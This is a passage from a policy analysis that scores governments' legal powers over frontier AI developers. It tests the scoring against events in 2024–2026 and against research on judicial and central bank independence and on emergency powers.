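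The administration finished the detailed framework by August 1 but has not published it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials previewed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to release it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September, but officials then declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

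The administration describes all this as cooperation. In its account, the 30 days would give officials time to find and fix security flaws, and the export letter was a last resort against a company that would not act. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official and vice chair of the White House's AI task force, wants Americans to trust AI companies "to do the right thing". He said in November that otherwise 535 legislators might write a law that "could kill the industry" (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*).

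In October, though, Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He said the government had imposed them on Anthropic within two hours of the company refusing to pull a model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

Remarks like that are why critics doubt the word "voluntary". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of American politics, an analyst concluded that events had proved him right to call the order a disguised approval system when Trump signed it. Lawyers call this kind of pressure jawboning, in which officials threaten to use one power to get something they could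 not order directly.

Before the export letter, Just Security offered another explanation, that leading developers may want such a process because it makes them official partners and keeps newer rivals out. OpenAI's own proposals, published on the day of the order, also implied a network of approved partners. The May testing agreements support this view, since the companies signed them before Commerce had threatened anyone with export controls. But postponing a launch loses sales, which makes it a larger concession than letting officials test a model, and Altman plainly did not want the delay. The export letter probably made the request much harder to refuse.

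None of this would change the American score, because a request that a company can lawfully refuse counts as level 0. The publisher should keep a log of known requests beside the index. Each entry would record who asked, what the company did, and which power officials could have used if it had refused. For GPT-5.6, that power would be export controls. A request that officials had no power to back up would be much weaker evidence of what a government can do.

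### How much formal law adds in China

In China, the same problem affects every power in the index. The Cyberspace Administration, which approves chatbots, is also an office of the Communist Party. A company can sue a government agency but normally not a Party body. In 2017 the country's chief justice, Zhou Qiang, told judges to resist "erroneous" Western ideas such as judicial independence.

China's leadership often acts before anyone cites a law. In November 2020 regulators summoned Jack Ma, founder of the payments company Ant Group, for a talk. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing, which would have raised about $34 billion, two days before trading was due to start. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips, although no published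 rule banned it.

One possible correction is to ignore restraints that nobody can enforce. Ignoring court review would raise China's illustrative average from 0.48 to 0.53, and also ignoring the legislature's role in approving a mobilization would raise it to 0.57. Even 0.57 looks too low for a government that stopped a $34 billion share sale in a day. The average stays low mostly because of how China's statutes are worded, and the leadership does not depend on that wording.

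China's laws still matter, mainly for officials below the top leadership. A county official or junior regulator needs some legal basis to requisition a building or impose a fine, and companies do win ordinary lawsuits against local agencies. Companies can also learn from the statutes what to prepare for, so officials don't have to ask. China's score is therefore a fair guide to what ordinary officials can demand of a developer, but a poor one to what the Politburo can demand.

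### Powers that fail in use

A formidable power can collapse quickly, as one did in South Korea. The country's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. President Yoon Suk Yeol did so late on December 3, 2024, and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside and voted 190–0 to end martial law, which was over about six hours after it began. Some commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag lawmakers out of the building. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

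Courts often stop officials who stretch a law. In 2026 American courts ruled on four powers that the Trump administration had read broadly. The government lost on emergency tariffs, on the order that kept an old coal plant open, and on one of the two supply-chain designations of Anthropic. It won on the other designation. These rulings suggest that a coder should not treat the arguable level of power as the likely one. But people sue when they expect to win, so the sample is biased toward government losses. The disputes over the export letter and the Defense Production Act ended before any court ruled.

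Punishing a company can also have effects that no statute describes. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the measures against Anthropic made contractors cautious and were followed by a surge in the public's use of Claude.

Staff may also refuse. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract. A compulsory order would have denied Google's managers that choice, but its engineers could still have quit.

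### Judges and central bankers

Researchers have measured the gap between law and practice for institutions on which far more data exists than on AI companies. In 2003 the economists Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt built two indices of judicial independence. One scored the legal rules that protect a country's highest court, and the other scored what happened to its judges, such as how long they actually served and whether their pay kept its value. Across 57 countries, faster economic growth went with independence in practice but not with independence on paper.

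James Melton and Tom Ginsburg found in 2014 that, of six common constitutional protections for judges, only the rules on selecting and removing them changed practice, and only when a constitution had both. Jerg Gutmann and Voigt found in 2020 that European Union member states with stronger formal protections tended to have courts that people saw as less independent. One plausible reason is that countries with trusted courts never needed to write so many rules.

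The central bank index of Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti had the same weakness, which they found by also counting how often each country changed its central bank governor. The average ranged from one change every 33 years in Iceland to one every 13 months in Argentina. Greater legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where governor turnover predicted inflation better. Turkey made its central bank legally independent in 2001, yet President Erdoğan dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021.

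These results suggest that legal scores work best where officials already obey the law. The index would therefore match practice better in Britain and Australia than in China, with the United States somewhere in between in 2026. The index also lacks a simple measure of practice like governor turnover. The closest equivalent would be a list of public confrontations between governments and technology companies, with the outcome of each. There are too few frontier developers for a useful list, so it would have to include telecoms companies and cloud providers.

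### Emergency powers and disaster deaths

In 2021, Bjørnskov and Voigt tested the separate question of whether strong powers on paper help a government protect people. They used their scores for emergency constitutions, which they now called the Index of Emergency Powers. They studied natural disasters because governments do not cause earthquakes or storms, so the disasters come close to a natural experiment.

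The data cover 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, but only for years when a disaster affected at least one person in a thousand. There are up to 1,511 observations, and governments declared a state of emergency in 23% of them. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored the ease of declaring an emergency separately from the powers it brings. They then estimated how each half of the index related to the number of people killed, controlling for the number affected, deaths in the previous year, income, population, type of government and other differences between countries.

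More people died in disasters where constitutions gave the executive more power. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this difference. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no significant difference overall, though it did for some types of disaster. In severe disasters, governments with more emergency powers also committed more abuses such as torture and political killings. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that many governments use disasters as a pretext for using their extra powers to pursue other goals.

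Bjørnskov and Voigt found almost no correlation between a country's exposure to disasters and its score, which is evidence against explaining the pattern by disaster-prone countries writing stronger emergency clauses. Weak administration is harder to rule out. A state with corrupt inspectors and poor hospitals would lose more people in an earthquake, and its leaders might also have given themselves broad emergency powers in the constitution. The study controls for income and the size of government, but these only partly reflect the quality of administration.

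Bjørnskov and Voigt found the same pattern whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If the legal powers themselves did the damage, it should appear mainly when governments invoke them. Bjørnskov and Voigt think that the text influences governments even without a formal declaration, but the text may simply reflect a habit of unchecked rule, which fits the result at least as well. Earlier research does not settle the question. Davenport found in 1996 that countries with emergency clauses repressed their people less, while Keith and Poe found in 2004 that tighter limits on the executive went with more abuse.

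The study does give a practical reason to publish separate scores for reach and freedom from restraint. Its two halves showed different patterns, which a single combined score would have hidden.

### Tests for the indicator

The most direct test is to code the laws as they stood on December 31, 2024, and compare the codes with what governments did over the next two years. The rough version below uses events already described.

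| Event | What a coder would have found in 2024 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Britain orders Apple to keep access to encrypted data (January 2025) | Technical capability notice, level 3 | Yes |
| British ministers run a steelworks (April 2025) | No suitable power | Yes, but Parliament created one in a day |
| Washington gets a veto inside US Steel (June 2025) | Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, level 2 | Yes |
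| A Dutch minister blocks decisions at Nexperia (September 2025) | A 1952 act that nobody had used | Yes, if the coder found it |
| The energy secretary lets a grid operator order Texas data centers onto backup power (January 2026) | Federal Power Act, level 1 | Yes |
| The Pentagon threatens to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on its terms (February 2026) | Defense Production Act, clear level 1, arguable level 3 | Only on the arguable reading |
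| Commerce makes Anthropic withdraw two models (June 2026) | Export controls, level 1 | No |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at officials' request (June 2026) | No duty to comply | Outside the index |

The coding works well for steel, chips and electricity, but poorly for the two cases in which the American government changed who could use a frontier model. Those are the kind of cases the index is meant to measure.

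A proper version would have someone who has never seen the scores pick the events, drawing on many countries and including cases in which a government tried and failed. The coders will also know how the events turned out, which will bias their reading of the old laws. To reduce this bias, a language model whose training data stops in 2024 could code the same provisions, since it cannot have read about the export letter. China would remain hard to assess, because its government rarely makes its demands public.

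Testing scores against events can reveal scores that are too low, but it does little to identify scores that are too high, because events don't show whether an unused power would work. To find those, the publisher could track court decisions on every provision that coders marked as unsettled. It could also ask lawyers at cloud and telecoms companies whether they would expect to win if they refused a given order.

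The scores should also differ from measures that already exist. If they rose and fell almost exactly with a democracy index, they would add almost no information. Bjørnskov and Voigt's indicator differs from such an index, because democracies and autocracies have the same average score on it.

The American government may provide a way to test the score. On November 4 Michael promised that within "the next week or two" his task force would list all the laws that apply to domestic AI developers. He had earlier called existing laws "more than sufficient", according to Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026). The list does not appear to have been published. If it is, coders could count how many of its entries they had missed. But officials might leave out powers they would rather not discuss and include others that a court would reject.

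### What a high score means

Some readers will treat a high score as a warning. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that the American executive can already pull a model from the market without fixed criteria or published reasons, and that a president could use this power to punish a company whose chatbot he considers biased. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a competitor of a company the president's family had invested in. The James Madison Institute argues more generally that a government able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, and that these may become harmful.

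Others worry more about a low score. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* condemns the June letter as arbitrary but says truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, because private companies should not decide what risks society bears. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. He also asked for protection against political favoritism. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants officials to have milder options than switching a model off.

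The two camps agree on much. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Several bipartisan bills would create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam in *United States*. The camps disagree mainly over whether such limits would hold. People persuaded by the research on judges and central banks will doubt that a well-drafted clause can restrain a determined president, and may prefer that he never get the power.

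The events of 2026 count against relying on that preference. Commerce took Fable 5 offline without a clear statute, and the lack of one left Anthropic with no hearing, no deadline and no stated standard to meet. A defender of weak powers could answer that the shaky legal basis may have helped end the order after 18 days, and that a clear statute would have let officials keep it in place longer.

The scoring rule handles this dispute badly. The American cut-off score is now 0.27, from a reach of 1 and a freedom of 0.8. Suppose Congress let officials withdraw any model from everyone, but only after a finding of danger, for a limited time and subject to court review. Reach would rise to 3, freedom would fall to 0.4, and the score would be 0.40. If a judge also had to approve each order in advance, the new law would score 0.20. Since the index uses the highest-scoring provision, the published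 score would stay at the export letter's 0.27, even though Congress had granted the most far-reaching power of its kind in American law.

The publisher should therefore print both parts of the score, reach and freedom. A reach of 3 with a freedom of 0.2 roughly describes the law that Amodei asked for, while a reach of 1 with a freedom of 0.8 describes the power that officials used against his company. Readers should look first for high freedom if they fear a coup, and for high reach if they fear a dangerous model.
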